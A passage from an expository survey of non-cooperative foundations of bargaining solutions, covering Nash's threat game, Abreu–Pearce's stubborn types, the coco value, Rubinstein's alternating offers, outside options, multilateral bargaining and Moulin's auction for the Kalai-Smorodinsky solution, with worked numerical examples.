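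Nash recognised the problem and assumed that an umpire holds the players to their threats as well as to any agreement they reach. The argument is then valid, but this assumption is much stronger than assuming that somebody enforces agreements. Courts routinely enforce contracts that both parties wanted, whereas it is hard to think of an institution that would make two people carry out a plan they both now regret.

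Without the umpire, the example has no single answer. After a breakdown the couple would presumably play some equilibrium of the original game. They could both go to baseball, both go to the theatre, or randomise and get −0.035 and −0.105 on average. If the payoffs from that equilibrium are the disagreement point, player 1's share of the agreement is 1, 0 or 0.535 respectively. The randomised equilibrium happens to give the players their security levels. So the umpire also removes an ambiguity in this game, and who gains from the umpire depends on which equilibrium the couple would otherwise have expected.

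The formula accounts for the harm a threat does to the player who makes it. If carrying out a harsher threat would lower player 1's payoff by a further c and player 2's by a further D, switching to it changes player 1's final payoff by (D − c)/2. Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate this with a game in which the top row is (1, 5) and (2, 4) and the bottom row is (0, 0) twice. Player 1 would never choose the bottom row for its own sake, and without bargaining the players would end up at (1, 5). With threats, δ* = 0 and σ = 6, so each gets 3. If the bottom-left cell is (−1, 0) instead, the threat hurts player 1 more, δ* falls to −1, and the players get 2.5 and 3.5.

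Security levels don't reflect this change. In both versions, player 1 can guarantee 1 and player 2 can guarantee 0, so a split based on those levels gives player 1 a payoff of 3.5. The threat game handles the change better, but it treats the loss player 1 would take by carrying out the threat only as an amount to subtract, never as a reason to doubt that player 1 would do it.

### Threats as play while the talks continue

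Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, offer an answer to the problem of enforcing threats. They first formalise a suggestion about equilibrium selection that Nash made for his two-stage game but did not pursue. They then use similar reasoning to select an equilibrium when two players meet repeatedly and can sign contracts about future play. This again gives Nash's bargaining with threats solution, and they describe enforcing threats in this setting as "much less problematic". The analysis extends to stochastic games, in which the game can change over time.

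Repetition helps because a player can carry out the threat before there is a contract, where the other player can see it, instead of waiting for a final breakdown. The umpire still has to enforce the contract, but no longer the threats.

The earlier *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) uses a different selection argument and shows how a self-interested player might keep up a painful threat. In its model, the players choose actions and collect payoffs in every round until one accepts the other's offer, and a contract then fixes their play for good. If both are known to be rational, a wide range of divisions can occur in equilibrium. The model therefore adds a small chance that each player is a stubborn type, who announces a demand and a way of playing and follows that plan however low the resulting payoff. A rational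 player can imitate such a type, and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition.

Suppose in the couple's game that player 1 demands 0.45 and goes to baseball every evening, while player 2 demands 0.75 and goes to the theatre. Each evening apart gives them −0.6 and −0.5. Player 2 could give in and get 0.55. Waiting is worthwhile for player 2 only if player 1 is likely enough to give in soon, and in equilibrium player 1 gives in at exactly the rate that makes player 2 indifferent. If r is the interest rate, this rate is

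r × (0.55 + 0.5)/(0.75 − 0.55) = 5.25r.

The same calculation for player 2 gives r × (0.25 + 0.6)/(0.45 − 0.25) = 4.25r.

The longer a player holds out, the more likely it seems that they are stubborn. This probability grows at the rate at which a rational player would have given in, which is faster for player 1. In equilibrium, both players' probabilities must reach 100% at the same moment, because a rational player would give in on learning that the other never will. Player 2 makes up the difference by sometimes giving in at the very start. If each player has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stubborn, given the position they have announced, player 2 gives in immediately with a probability of about 73%. With a one-in-a-million chance, that probability is about 93%, and it approaches 100% as the chance of stubbornness shrinks further.

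Player 1's action while waiting matters as much as the demand. If player 1 went to the theatre every evening, player 2 would get 1 each time and have no reason to settle for 0.55. Going to baseball hurts player 1, but it also makes waiting worse for player 2, so a rational player 1 is willing to keep doing it even though no one enforces the threat.

Abreu and Pearce prove that as the chances of stubbornness shrink, without one becoming vastly smaller than the other, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium gives both players nearly their payoffs from Nash's threat game. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends subgame perfection to players who are unsure about each other. The interest rate doesn't have to be low, and the result also holds when stubborn types follow complicated plans that respond to what the other player does.

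The result depends on several assumptions. The possible types must include one that makes Nash's demand and plays Nash's threat, although the economists say that a rich enough set of types would also work. Stubborn players must announce their type truthfully. Both players must have the same interest rate, since player 1 would have an extra advantage if player 2 were more impatient. The players must also be able to sign contracts, because in repeated games without them a small chance of stubbornness generally leaves many equilibria. For trade disputes or long strikes, where the costs build up day by day, these assumptions seem easier to accept than Nash's umpire. They fit less well when a threat can be carried out only once, though the extension to stochastic games may cover some of those cases.

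### The coco value

Neither model says what the players should do if one knows something that the other doesn't. Kalai and Kalai (2013), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, address this by splitting the game into two parts. With payoff tables A and B,

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

In the first part, the players always get the same payoff. The second part is a zero-sum game over who gets more. The *coco value* (short for cooperative-competitive) is the highest payoff in the first part plus the value of the second. Player 1's coco value is σ/2 + δ*/2, as in Nash's formula. For the couple, the first part is worth 0.5 to each and the second is worth −0.05 to player 1, so they again get 0.45 and 0.55.

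Kalai and Kalai point out that other theorists' solutions for games with threats, including those of Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten, agree with Nash's under transferable utility. Several of these theorists use a different bargaining solution, such as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but when payoffs trade one for one, all of these solutions split the gain over disagreement equally. Without transferable utility, they generally differ.

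In their main example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport, where they can sell 40 hot dogs, and a beach. They split the sales if they choose the same place. Player 1 earns $1 per hot dog and player 2 earns $2. Half the time it is sunny and the beach has 200 customers, and otherwise it has none. Suppose only player 1 knows the weather.

If they share this information, they do best on a sunny day when player 1 goes to the airport and player 2 goes to the beach, which earns them $440 together. On a cloudy day, they do best when player 2 goes to the airport, which earns $80. The average is $260, or $130 each. In the zero-sum part, player 1 keeps the weather secret and does best by choosing the beach when it is sunny and the airport when it is cloudy. Player 2's best reply is the beach, and player 1 loses $15. The coco value is therefore $115 for player 1 and $145 for player 2.

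Repeating the calculation with different people informed shows what the forecast is worth. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| | Player 2 doesn't know the weather | Player 2 knows the weather |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 doesn't know** | 95, 145 | 85, 175 |
| **Player 1 knows** | 115, 145 | 100, 160 |

If only player 1 learns the weather, player 1 gains all of the $20 that the information adds to the two players' joint profit. If only player 2 learns it, player 2 gains $30, of which $10 comes from player 1, because the information also makes player 2 a stronger opponent.

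Kalai and Kalai show how players could reach these payoffs. Before anyone sees a forecast, the sellers can agree to share their profits equally and have player 1 pay player 2 a fixed $15. Each then wants their total profit to be as large as possible, so player 1 has no reason to lie about the weather.

If the players already have their information, each first seals in an envelope a report of what they know and the action they would take in a fight. They then open the envelopes and cooperate. Afterwards they work out what each would have earned from the sealed actions, and one pays the other so that each ends up with half of their actual combined earnings, plus half of their lead in the imagined fight or minus half of their deficit.

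In this protocol, players who cooperate never carry out their threats, which only determine the side payment. But if one player refuses to take part, the sealed actions take effect, so the protocol still relies on commitment. It also doesn't force anyone to cooperate, since both players can refuse and play any equilibrium of the original game. In the equilibria where both take part, either each gets their coco value or both get less than theirs by the same amount.

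The question of whether a threat should count at all also arises for the coco value. Kalai and Kalai discuss two neighbours who share a lawn. Only player 1 can water it, which gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 5. If nobody waters, both get 0. Player 1 would water even without being paid, but the coco value gives each player 3, so player 2 has to pay 2. Player 2 might prefer to walk away and wait for player 1 to water. But player 1 could walk away first, leaving a gardener irrevocable instructions to water only if player 2 pays 4. Kalai and Kalai see the even split as a balance between these competing commitments, but accept that it looks less natural if player 1 owns the lawn and player 2 only enjoys looking at it.

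The protocol with sealed actions also assumes that everyone eventually learns the payoffs of every action, including the ones nobody took. This is reasonable when the payoffs depend on the weather or a market price, but not when they depend on how hard somebody worked or how much they like a painting. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when such information stays private permanently, no negotiating procedure can, in general, guarantee that a buyer and a seller make every worthwhile trade.

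## Alternating offers: Rubinstein's bargaining game

Both of Nash's protocols need someone to hold the players to a demand or a threat that they might prefer to drop. The game in Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 paper *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* needs no such commitments. Player 1 proposes a division of the pie, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 refuses, one round passes, then player 2 proposes and player 1 answers. They keep taking turns until one of them accepts. Earlier offers don't bind the players, and there is no last round. Impatience gives them a reason to agree. If they agree after t rounds of delay, player i gets δ^t × u_i(x_i), where the *discount factor* δ is a number between 0 and 1. If they never agree, both get 0.

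Osborne builds up to Rubinstein's game from a version with a deadline, where the result depends heavily on who makes the final offer. If there is only one round, player 1 takes everything. If there are two, player 2 could take everything in the second, which is worth δ in the first, so player 1 has to offer player 2 a share of δ. With δ = 0.9 and both players valuing pie in proportion to its size, player 1's share is 1 with one round, then 0.1, 0.91, 0.181 and 0.837 with two, three, four and five. As the deadline moves further away, the share converges to 1/(1 + δ), or about 0.526. Player 1 gets the same share in the game without a deadline, but the proof is different because there is no final round to reason back from.

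### What waiting is worth

Suppose that player 1 always proposes the same division x = (x1, x2) and player 2 always proposes y = (y1, y2). A responder accepts any share that is worth more than refusing and waiting a round. Proposers therefore have no reason to offer more than waiting is worth, and if they offer less, they get a refusal. So in equilibrium

u1(y1) = δ × u1(x1) and u2(x2) = δ × u2(y2).

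In the pie example, where u1 = x1 and u2 = √x2, these equations become y1 = δx1 and x2 = δ²y2. Since each division adds up to 1, the solution is

x1 = (1 + δ)/(1 + δ + δ²).

At δ = 0.9, player 1 proposes (0.701, 0.299) and player 2 would propose (0.631, 0.369). Player 2 accepts 0.299, which is worth √0.299 ≈ 0.547, because refusing would bring 0.369 a round later, worth the same 0.9 × √0.369 ≈ 0.547. If player 1 asked for more than 0.701, player 2 would refuse, and player 1 would get 0.631 a round later, worth only 0.9 × 0.631 ≈ 0.568. So neither player gains by deviating.

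### Why there is no other equilibrium

The strategies above are stationary, but Rubinstein proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the same result, even when strategies can depend on the full history of play. Avner Shaked and John Sutton later found a shorter proof, which Binmore and colleagues reproduce in their 1989 survey.

Whenever player 1 is about to propose, the players face the same game as at the start. Let m and M be the lowest and highest payoffs player 1 can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game. Let M2 be the highest equilibrium payoff player 2 can get when player 2 is about to propose.

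- When player 1 proposes, player 2 can get at most δ × M2 by refusing, and so accepts anything worth more. Player 1 can therefore secure almost 1 − δ²M2², so m is at least that.
- When player 2 proposes, player 1 can get at least δm by refusing. That leaves player 2 at most √(1 − δm), so M2 is no higher than that.

Together, these give m ≥ 1 − δ²(1 − δm). At δ = 0.9, this is m ≥ 0.19 + 0.729m. Since m is at least 0, it is also at least 0.19. Substituting each new lower bound into the right-hand side raises it to 0.329, then 0.429, and so on toward 0.701. The same argument with the highest and lowest payoffs swapped gives M ≤ 0.19 + 0.729M. Starting from M ≤ 1, the upper bound falls to 0.919, 0.860, 0.817, and so on toward 0.701. The lowest and highest payoffs are equal, so player 1 gets 0.701 in every equilibrium.

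The players must also agree at once. If player 2 refused the first proposal, player 1 could get at most 0.568.

The proof also works for other utility functions whenever both are concave, meaning that each extra slice of pie is worth no more than the last. But it depends on how delay hurts the players. Suppose each round costs player i a fixed amount c_i instead of a fraction of the payoff. If player 1 has the lower cost, player 1 gets the whole pie. If player 2 has the lower cost, player 1 gets only c_2. If the costs are equal and less than the whole pie, there are many equilibria, and when the costs are small, some of these equilibria involve a delay before agreement.

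Uniqueness also requires a small enough unit of money. If the players divide a dollar in whole cents and δ is above 0.99, every division is an equilibrium outcome. Waiting a round then costs less than a cent, so a player who expects a certain share will refuse anything a cent lower. Binmore and colleagues think that people usually measure money more finely than the cost of delay. That seems doubtful for some everyday bargaining. A week's delay at 10% interest a year reduces the value of a $5,000 share by about $10, and people dividing $10,000 may well bargain in steps of $100.

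### Why the two proposals have the same Nash product

The equations for the two proposals lead straight to the Nash bargaining solution. Replace u2(x2) with δ × u2(y2), and then δ × u1(x1) with u1(y1):

u1(x1) × u2(x2) = δ × u1(x1) × u2(y2) = u1(y1) × u2(y2).

So the two proposals have the same Nash product for every δ. Along the frontier, the product rises up to the Nash bargaining solution and falls after it, so the proposals must lie on opposite sides of the solution. As δ approaches 1, delay barely reduces payoffs and the proposals get closer together. Since the solution is always between them, both converge to it.

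| δ | Player 1 proposes | Player 2 proposes | Nash product of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.857, 0.143 | 0.429, 0.571 | 0.324 |
| 0.9 | 0.701, 0.299 | 0.631, 0.369 | 0.383 |
| 0.99 | 0.670, 0.330 | 0.663, 0.337 | 0.385 |
| limit | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.385 |

Serrano points out that when δ is close to 1, even the proposals that players would make after a refusal are close to the final agreement. This again fits Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Hervé Moulin's protocol for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, by contrast, a refusal can lead to an offer that gives one player nothing.

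A value of δ close to 1 is also more realistic. When rounds are long, player 1 gains from going first, and it is unclear why a player who has just refused an offer should wait a full round before making a counteroffer. Both problems become smaller as the rounds get shorter. With weekly offers and 10% interest a year, δ is about 0.998, and the two proposals differ by only about 0.13% of the pie.

However, the proof demands more of the players when δ is close to 1. Each pass through the argument multiplies the gap between the lowest and highest possible payoffs by δ³, so narrowing the gap to 0.01 takes 15 passes at δ = 0.9 and 153 at δ = 0.99. Each pass requires the players to reason further about each other's reasoning. The protocol therefore comes closest to the Nash bargaining solution when it is least plausible that people follow the logic. They could still reach the same division by habit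 or by trial and error, but the proof doesn't show this.

### Impatience or the risk of breakdown

In the pie example, player 2 gets the smaller share in the demand game because they are risk-averse, and in the alternating-offers game because they are less patient. Rubinstein's game involves no risk, and u2 = √x2 only helps to describe how player 2 weighs a larger share against an earlier one. Squaring player 2's payoff δ^t × √x2 gives (δ²)^t × x2, which ranks every combination of share and date in the same order. So at δ = 0.9, player 2 behaves like someone who values pie in proportion to its size but has a discount factor of 0.81.

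Now suppose that nobody minds waiting, but each refusal ends the talks with probability p, leaving both players with 0. Refusing an offer is now a gamble, so the utilities must describe how the players rank gambles, as they do in Nash's axioms. The equations stay the same except that 1 − p replaces δ. If p = 0.1, the proposals are again (0.701, 0.299) and (0.631, 0.369), this time because player 2 is risk-averse.

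The two versions give different splits if player 2 dislikes risk but is as patient as player 1, so that both value the whole pie next round the same as 0.9 of it now. If impatience pushes them to agree, they split the pie almost evenly when the rounds are short, but if the risk of breakdown does, player 1 gets about two thirds. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows that each version has a unique equilibrium, which approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the incentive to settle becomes negligible, provided that the utilities and disagreement point used to compute that solution match the incentive.

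The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues combines impatience with the risk of breakdown. Let player i have a discount rate ρ_i, and let the talks break down at a rate λ, leaving player i with b_i. With very short rounds, the players reach an asymmetric Nash solution in which player i's weight is proportional to 1/(λ + ρ_i) and player i's disagreement payoff is λb_i/(λ + ρ_i). For example, suppose that ρ1 is 5% a year, ρ2 is 10%, both value pie in proportion to its size, and breakdown pays nothing. Player 1 then gets two thirds of the pie if there is no risk of breakdown, 60% if λ is 5% a year, and 51% if λ is 100%, because player 1's greater patience matters less as the risk rises.

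### What a player could get elsewhere

Economists often use the payoffs people could get elsewhere as the disagreement point, such as what workers bargaining over wages could earn in another job. The alternating-offers game shows when this is right.

Suppose both players value pie in proportion to its size and δ is close to 1. Whenever player 2 refuses an offer, they may leave for good and collect 0.3, in which case player 1 gets nothing. Without this *outside option*, player 2 would get about half, so the threat to leave for 0.3 isn't credible and the split stays at about one half. If the option were worth 0.6, the threat would be credible and player 1 would have to offer 0.6. The outside option thus sets a minimum for player 2's share, a result economists call the outside option principle.

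If player 2 instead gets 0.3 when the talks break down by chance, the 0.3 always affects the division. Refusing an offer is now less risky for player 2, so player 1 has to offer more. If each refusal has a 10% chance of ending the talks, player 1 proposes to keep 0.368, and player 2 proposes to leave player 1 with 0.332. As that chance shrinks towards zero, both proposals approach (0.35, 0.65), which gives player 2 the 0.3 plus half of the remaining 0.7.

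| What player 2 can get elsewhere | Split if player 2 may choose to take it | Split if player 2 gets it only after a random breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.35, 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 |

If only the losses from delay push a firm and its workers to settle a strike, the disagreement point is what each side receives during the strike. The wage workers could earn elsewhere only sets a minimum for the agreed wage. Using that outside wage as the disagreement point, as many models do, would overstate the workers' share whenever the other job is worse than the agreement they would reach without it.

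This conclusion depends on the rules. If players can leave right after the other refuses their offer, they can present the offer as final. Shaked found several equilibria in this case, some in which the other player believes the threat and others in which they don't. The principle can also fail when the outside option is itself a negotiation. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If the good is worth 1 to one buyer and 0.6 to the other, the principle predicts a price of about 0.6 when the players are patient. Yet subgame-perfect equilibria allow any price from 0.5 to 1, and some involve costly delay or a sale to the wrong buyer. Abreu and Manea need further restrictions on the equilibria to restore the principle.

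Uniqueness can also fail if the players can affect each other's payoffs while bargaining, as a union can by working slowly. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let an ordinary game determine the payoffs in each round that ends without agreement, and found that there can be many equilibria. Abreu and Pearce added stubborn players to this kind of setting to select one outcome.

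### Three players who must all agree

The obvious extension to three players has them take turns proposing a division, which both of the others must accept. Shaked showed that if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2, then for every division of the pie there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players agree on it immediately.

Suppose all three players value pie in proportion to its size and the equilibrium division is (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). Player 1 proposes first and would prefer a division such as (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). But in this equilibrium, proposing it would make everyone expect the next agreement to give the whole pie to player 2. Player 2 would therefore refuse, because the whole pie next round is worth at least 0.5 now, which is more than 0.3. Player 1 would end up with nothing instead of 0.05. Players 1 and 3 would go along with giving player 2 everything because if either proposed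 to keep some of it, the proposal would be refused and everyone would expect the whole pie to go to another player.

This doesn't work with two players. Waiting can never be worth more than δ to player 2, so player 2 accepts any share above δ, and player 1 can secure almost 1 − δ. With three players, player 1 would have to offer more than δ to both of the others, which is impossible if δ is at least 1/2. If player 1 proposes to keep anything, one of the others gets less than half and would refuse if promised the whole pie. With more players, someone is offered an even smaller share, so the argument works for lower δ, down to 1/4 with five players.

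The simplest repair is to consider only stationary equilibria, which rule out changes of expectation like these. Only one equilibrium then remains, with the players' shares in the proportions 1 : δ : δ², in the order in which they propose. At δ = 0.9 the shares are 0.369, 0.332 and 0.299, and they become equal as δ approaches 1. But stationarity removes the other equilibria by assumption, and Osborne comments that it isn't clear that the remaining one is the right choice. Because all players must agree, it is easy to punish a player who asks for more, and real bargainers may notice this.

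### Letting players leave with their share

Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, instead let a responder who accepts a proposal take their share and leave. Those who refuse go on bargaining with the proposer over what is left. Nobody can punish a player for accepting a good offer, because that player has already left.

In the three-player example, suppose that player 1 proposes and player 3 accepts x3. If player 2 refuses, players 1 and 2 are left with Rubinstein's two-player game over a pie of 1 − x3, with player 2 proposing. Its unique equilibrium gives player 2 a share of (1 − x3)/(1 + δ) one round later. So player 2 accepts x2 if

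x2 ≥ δ(1 − x3)/(1 + δ), which simplifies to x2 ≥ δx1.

The same holds for player 3, so the shares are in the proportions 1 : δ : δ. At δ = 0.9, player 1 gets 0.357 and the others get 0.321 each. Player 2 can no longer expect the whole pie after a refusal, because two-player bargaining has only one outcome. Krishna and Serrano extend this to any number of players by adding one player at a time, and the result approaches the Nash bargaining solution as δ approaches 1.

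Serrano traces the exit rule to an axiom called *consistency*, which Terje Lensberg used in 1988 to characterise the Nash solution. A solution is consistent if, when some players leave with their shares, applying it to the remaining players and pie doesn't change anybody's share. For example, suppose a third player with u3 = x3 joins the two players of the pie example. The product x1 × √x2 × x3 is largest at (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). If player 3 leaves with 0.4, players 1 and 2 have 0.6 to divide, and the Nash solution gives player 1 two thirds of it and player 2 one third, which is again 0.4 and 0.2. Here the axiom suggested the protocol, whereas a reduction usually starts with a solution and looks for a game that produces it.

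Others have reached the Nash solution by splitting the talks into two-person meetings. In *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution* (Suh and Wen, 2003), n players hold n − 1 sessions of Rubinstein's game, and after each session one player leaves with an agreed share. The equilibrium is again unique.

All these protocols allow partial agreements. That suits a company settling with its creditors one at a time, but not a treaty that takes effect only if every country signs it. The exit rule also requires the players to see one another's offers. Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, found several equilibrium outcomes, even with exit, when responders learn only their own shares. Player 2 then has to guess how much the proposer has promised player 3, and therefore how much would be left to bargain over.

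### Bargaining weights from who proposes

Britz, Herings and Predtetchinski (2010), in *Non-cooperative Support for the Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solution*, keep the requirement that everyone agree and use stationary equilibria. They allow almost any rule for choosing the next proposer, including random rules and rules that depend on who proposed last, as long as every player always has some chance of eventually proposing again. After each refusal, the talks break down with a small probability, in which case everyone gets 0.

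As that probability shrinks, the stationary equilibria converge to an asymmetric Nash solution, where each player's weight is the long-run fraction of rounds they would propose in if the talks went on forever. The weights are equal if the players take turns in a fixed order. If proposers are instead drawn at random with fixed probabilities, those probabilities are the weights. Who proposes first doesn't affect the limit.

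The fixed-probability case is easy to check for two players who value pie in proportion to its size. Let player 1 propose in each round with probability μ, and let V be the payoff player 1 expects before learning who will propose. Here δ is the chance that talks continue after a refusal. Player 1 gets δV as the responder and δV + (1 − δ) as the proposer, so

V = δV + μ(1 − δ),

which gives V = μ, whatever δ is.

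In the pie example, suppose player 2 always proposes after player 1, and a coin toss decides who proposes after player 2. Player 1 would then propose in a third of the rounds, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The agreed split maximises x1^(1/3) × (√x2)^(2/3), so the players divide the pie equally. Player 2's more frequent proposals exactly make up for their risk aversion. The result would be the same if each player tended to keep the turn for many rounds, provided player 2 still had it two thirds of the time.

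The proof requires the payoff set to have a smooth frontier. Klaus Kultti and Hannu Vartiainen had already shown that, when proposers take turns and there are three or more players, convergence to the Nash solution can fail without smoothness.

Duman and Trockel also obtained an even split with these weights in the demand game, but only by having the two players disagree about the odds. Here the weights come from rules that everyone knows, which is a more natural source of unequal bargaining power. But any weights can result from some such rule, so the modeller has to justify the rule by how the negotiation really works. Serrano's *Sixty-Seven Years of the Nash Program* (2020) describes later models by Britz and colleagues and by Tomohiko Kawamori in which the chance of proposing next depends on who refused the last offer. These models also lead to a weighted Nash solution, so a player's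 bargaining power can come from how likely they are to propose next after a refusal.

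## Bidding to propose: a game that yields the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Alternating offers lead to the Nash bargaining solution, so anyone who doubts Nash's axioms has reason to doubt that result too. Critics usually object to independence of irrelevant alternatives, which implies that capping player 1's share at two thirds would not change how the players divide the pie. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces this axiom, keeps Nash's other three, and shows that the resulting four also determine a single solution.

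### Measuring against the best case

A player's *aspiration level* is the highest payoff they could get if the other player got only the disagreement payoff. When both disagreement payoffs are 0, the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives both players the same fraction of their aspiration levels and makes that fraction as large as possible.

In the pie example, the whole pie is worth 1 to either player, so the two payoffs must be equal:

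x1 = √(1 − x1), or x1² + x1 − 1 = 0.

This gives player 1 a share x1 ≈ 0.618 of the pie and player 2 a share of 0.382, compared with 0.667 and 0.333 in the Nash solution. The players' payoffs are equal only because both aspiration levels are 1. Doubling player 2's payoffs would not change this division, but it would change the egalitarian solution, which equalises the payoffs themselves.

With the two-thirds cap, player 1's aspiration level drops to 2/3. The condition becomes x1 = (2/3)√(1 − x1), and player 1's share falls to about 0.481. Some people will find this more sensible than no change. But player 1 loses more than a fifth of their share because of a cap that only rules out shares they weren't getting anyway, so Nash's side of the argument has some force.

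The replacement axiom is *individual monotonicity*. If the set of reachable payoffs grows but player 1's aspiration level stays the same, player 2 must not end up worse off, and the same must hold with the players swapped.

The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose two firms can choose between ventures that pay them (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.8, 0.8), or draw lots among these. The Nash solution is (0.8, 0.8). Now suppose a new venture becomes available that pays (1, 0.78). For any given payoff to firm 1, firm 2 can now get at least as much as before, and usually more. But the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.78), which leaves firm 2 worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.8, 0.8) to about (0.82, 0.82).

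The pie example also shows why the new axioms leave only one solution. Drawing lots among (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.618, 0.618) gives the players a smaller set of payoffs. This set is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency pick (0.618, 0.618). The full set contains the smaller one and has the same aspiration levels, so by monotonicity neither player can get less than 0.618 in the full problem. No reachable pair gives one player more than that without giving the other less, so the solution must be (0.618, 0.618). The same argument works for other problems after rescaling the payoffs so that both aspiration levels are 1.

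The two solutions are closer than the dispute over irrelevant alternatives suggests. Peitler (2024) points out in *Rational Bargaining* that both satisfy a weaker independence condition, under which removing alternatives changes nothing as long as the old solution and both players' highest payoffs remain available. So when a removal leaves the old solutions available, it can change one but not the other only if it lowers a player's highest payoff, as the two-thirds cap does.

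### Moulin's auction

Moulin (1984), in *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, found a protocol that leads to this solution, in which the players compete for the right to propose. Serrano's 2004 survey gives the version for two players:

1. Both players simultaneously bid a number between 0 and 1.
2. The higher bidder proposes a division. If the bids are equal, player 1 proposes.
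3. The other player accepts or refuses. After a refusal, the refuser makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer with a probability equal to the winning bid. Otherwise the talks end and both players get 0.

A player who makes the final offer takes everything. Refusing is therefore worth the winning bid times the refuser's aspiration level, and the proposer has to offer at least that much. A higher bid makes a player more likely to propose, but it also raises the amount that player must then offer.

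Suppose that player 2 bids p in the pie example. Player 1 can match the bid, propose, and give player 2 a payoff of p. This takes p² of the pie, so player 1 keeps 1 − p². Or player 1 can bid slightly less, let player 2 propose, and get p. Player 1 chooses whichever is larger, and since every outcome is efficient, player 2 does best by making the larger one as small as possible. That happens when the two are equal:

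1 − p² = p, so p ≈ 0.618.

| Player 2's bid | Player 1's payoff from proposing | Player 1's payoff from letting player 2 propose | Player 2's payoff after player 1's best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.7 | 0.548 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.447 |

There is another way to see that no other outcome is possible. A bid of 0.618 guarantees either player a payoff of at least 0.618. If the bid wins, the bidder can make an acceptable proposal and keep 0.618. If it loses, the winning bid is at least 0.618, and the bidder can get at least that much by refusing the winner's proposal. No division gives one player more than 0.618 without giving the other less, so both get exactly 0.618. Unlike the alternating-offers game, which only approaches the Nash solution as δ approaches 1, this game reaches the Kalai-Smorodinsky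 solution exactly.

The result depends on the higher bidder becoming the proposer. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, describe the bids in terms of *resistance*, the probability that the talks collapse if the other player refuses. In these terms, the player who bids less resistance proposes in Moulin's game. If the player who bid more resistance proposed instead, both would bid a resistance of 1 and the proposer would take the whole pie, because the other player would get nothing by refusing.

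They also suggest a version that looks less like an auction, in which both sides harden their positions at the same pace until one stops and makes a proposal. In the pie example, this happens when the chance of collapse reaches about 38%, and the division is the same.

Either way, something must make the talks collapse with the stated probability, even though both players would then prefer to keep talking. Play never reaches this point in equilibrium, but the proposer's bargaining power comes entirely from the possibility that it could. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn cite experiments in which people turn down unfair ultimatums at a cost to themselves. This makes some resistance believable, but hardly a resistance of exactly 38%. As with Nash's threats, it is easier to imagine an umpire running this lottery than the two players running it themselves.

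### What follows a refusal

Serrano compares Moulin's game with alternating offers in an example where the two solutions are further apart. Player 1 still values pie in proportion to its size. Player 2 does too, up to half the pie, but each unit beyond that adds only 0.2 to player 2's payoff.

The Nash division is an even split for any slope between 0 and 1, because moving away from it in either direction lowers the product of the payoffs. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on the slope because the whole pie's value to player 2 depends on it and is now only 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. In the auction, player 1 gets 1 − 0.6p by proposing and p by letting player 2 propose. These are equal at p = 0.625, so player 1 gets 0.625 and player 2 gets 0.375.

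| Player 2's payoff from a share x2 | Nash division | Kalai-Smorodinsky division |
|---|---|---|
| x2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| √x2 | 0.667, 0.333 | 0.618, 0.382 |
| fourth root of x2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.724, 0.276 |
| x2 up to half, then a slope of 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.625, 0.375 |

Risk aversion hurts player 2 less in the auction when player 2's payoff is a root of x2, because the whole pie still gives a payoff of 1 and the threat of taking all of it is just as strong. If the slope of the payoff instead falls after half the pie, the threat weakens and player 2 does worse.

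The reason is what happens after a refusal. In the alternating-offers game with δ = 0.9 and the slope of 0.2, player 1 proposes (0.549, 0.451). If player 2 refuses, the next proposal is (0.494, 0.506). The equilibrium conditions depend on player 2's payoffs from 0.451 and 0.506 of the pie, but not on those from 0.8 or all of it. In the auction, a refusal gives player 2 a 62.5% chance of taking everything, so the bids depend on player 2's payoffs from 0.375 of the pie and from the whole pie, but not on those from shares in between.

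Nash defended independence of irrelevant alternatives by saying that there is "no action at a distance" in bargaining. Serrano notes that this is true of alternating offers but not of Moulin's auction. So someone choosing between the two solutions for a real dispute should ask what each side expects to happen after a refusal. The Nash solution fits better if they expect a slightly different offer, as in most wage talks, while the case for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is stronger if they expect an ultimatum.

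### Protocols that reach both solutions

Some protocols lead to either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, depending on a single feature of the rules. According to Serrano's 2020 survey, Marco Fiaccadori's 2008 thesis used an alternating-offers procedure that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when the costs of disagreement are high and to the Nash solution when they are small.

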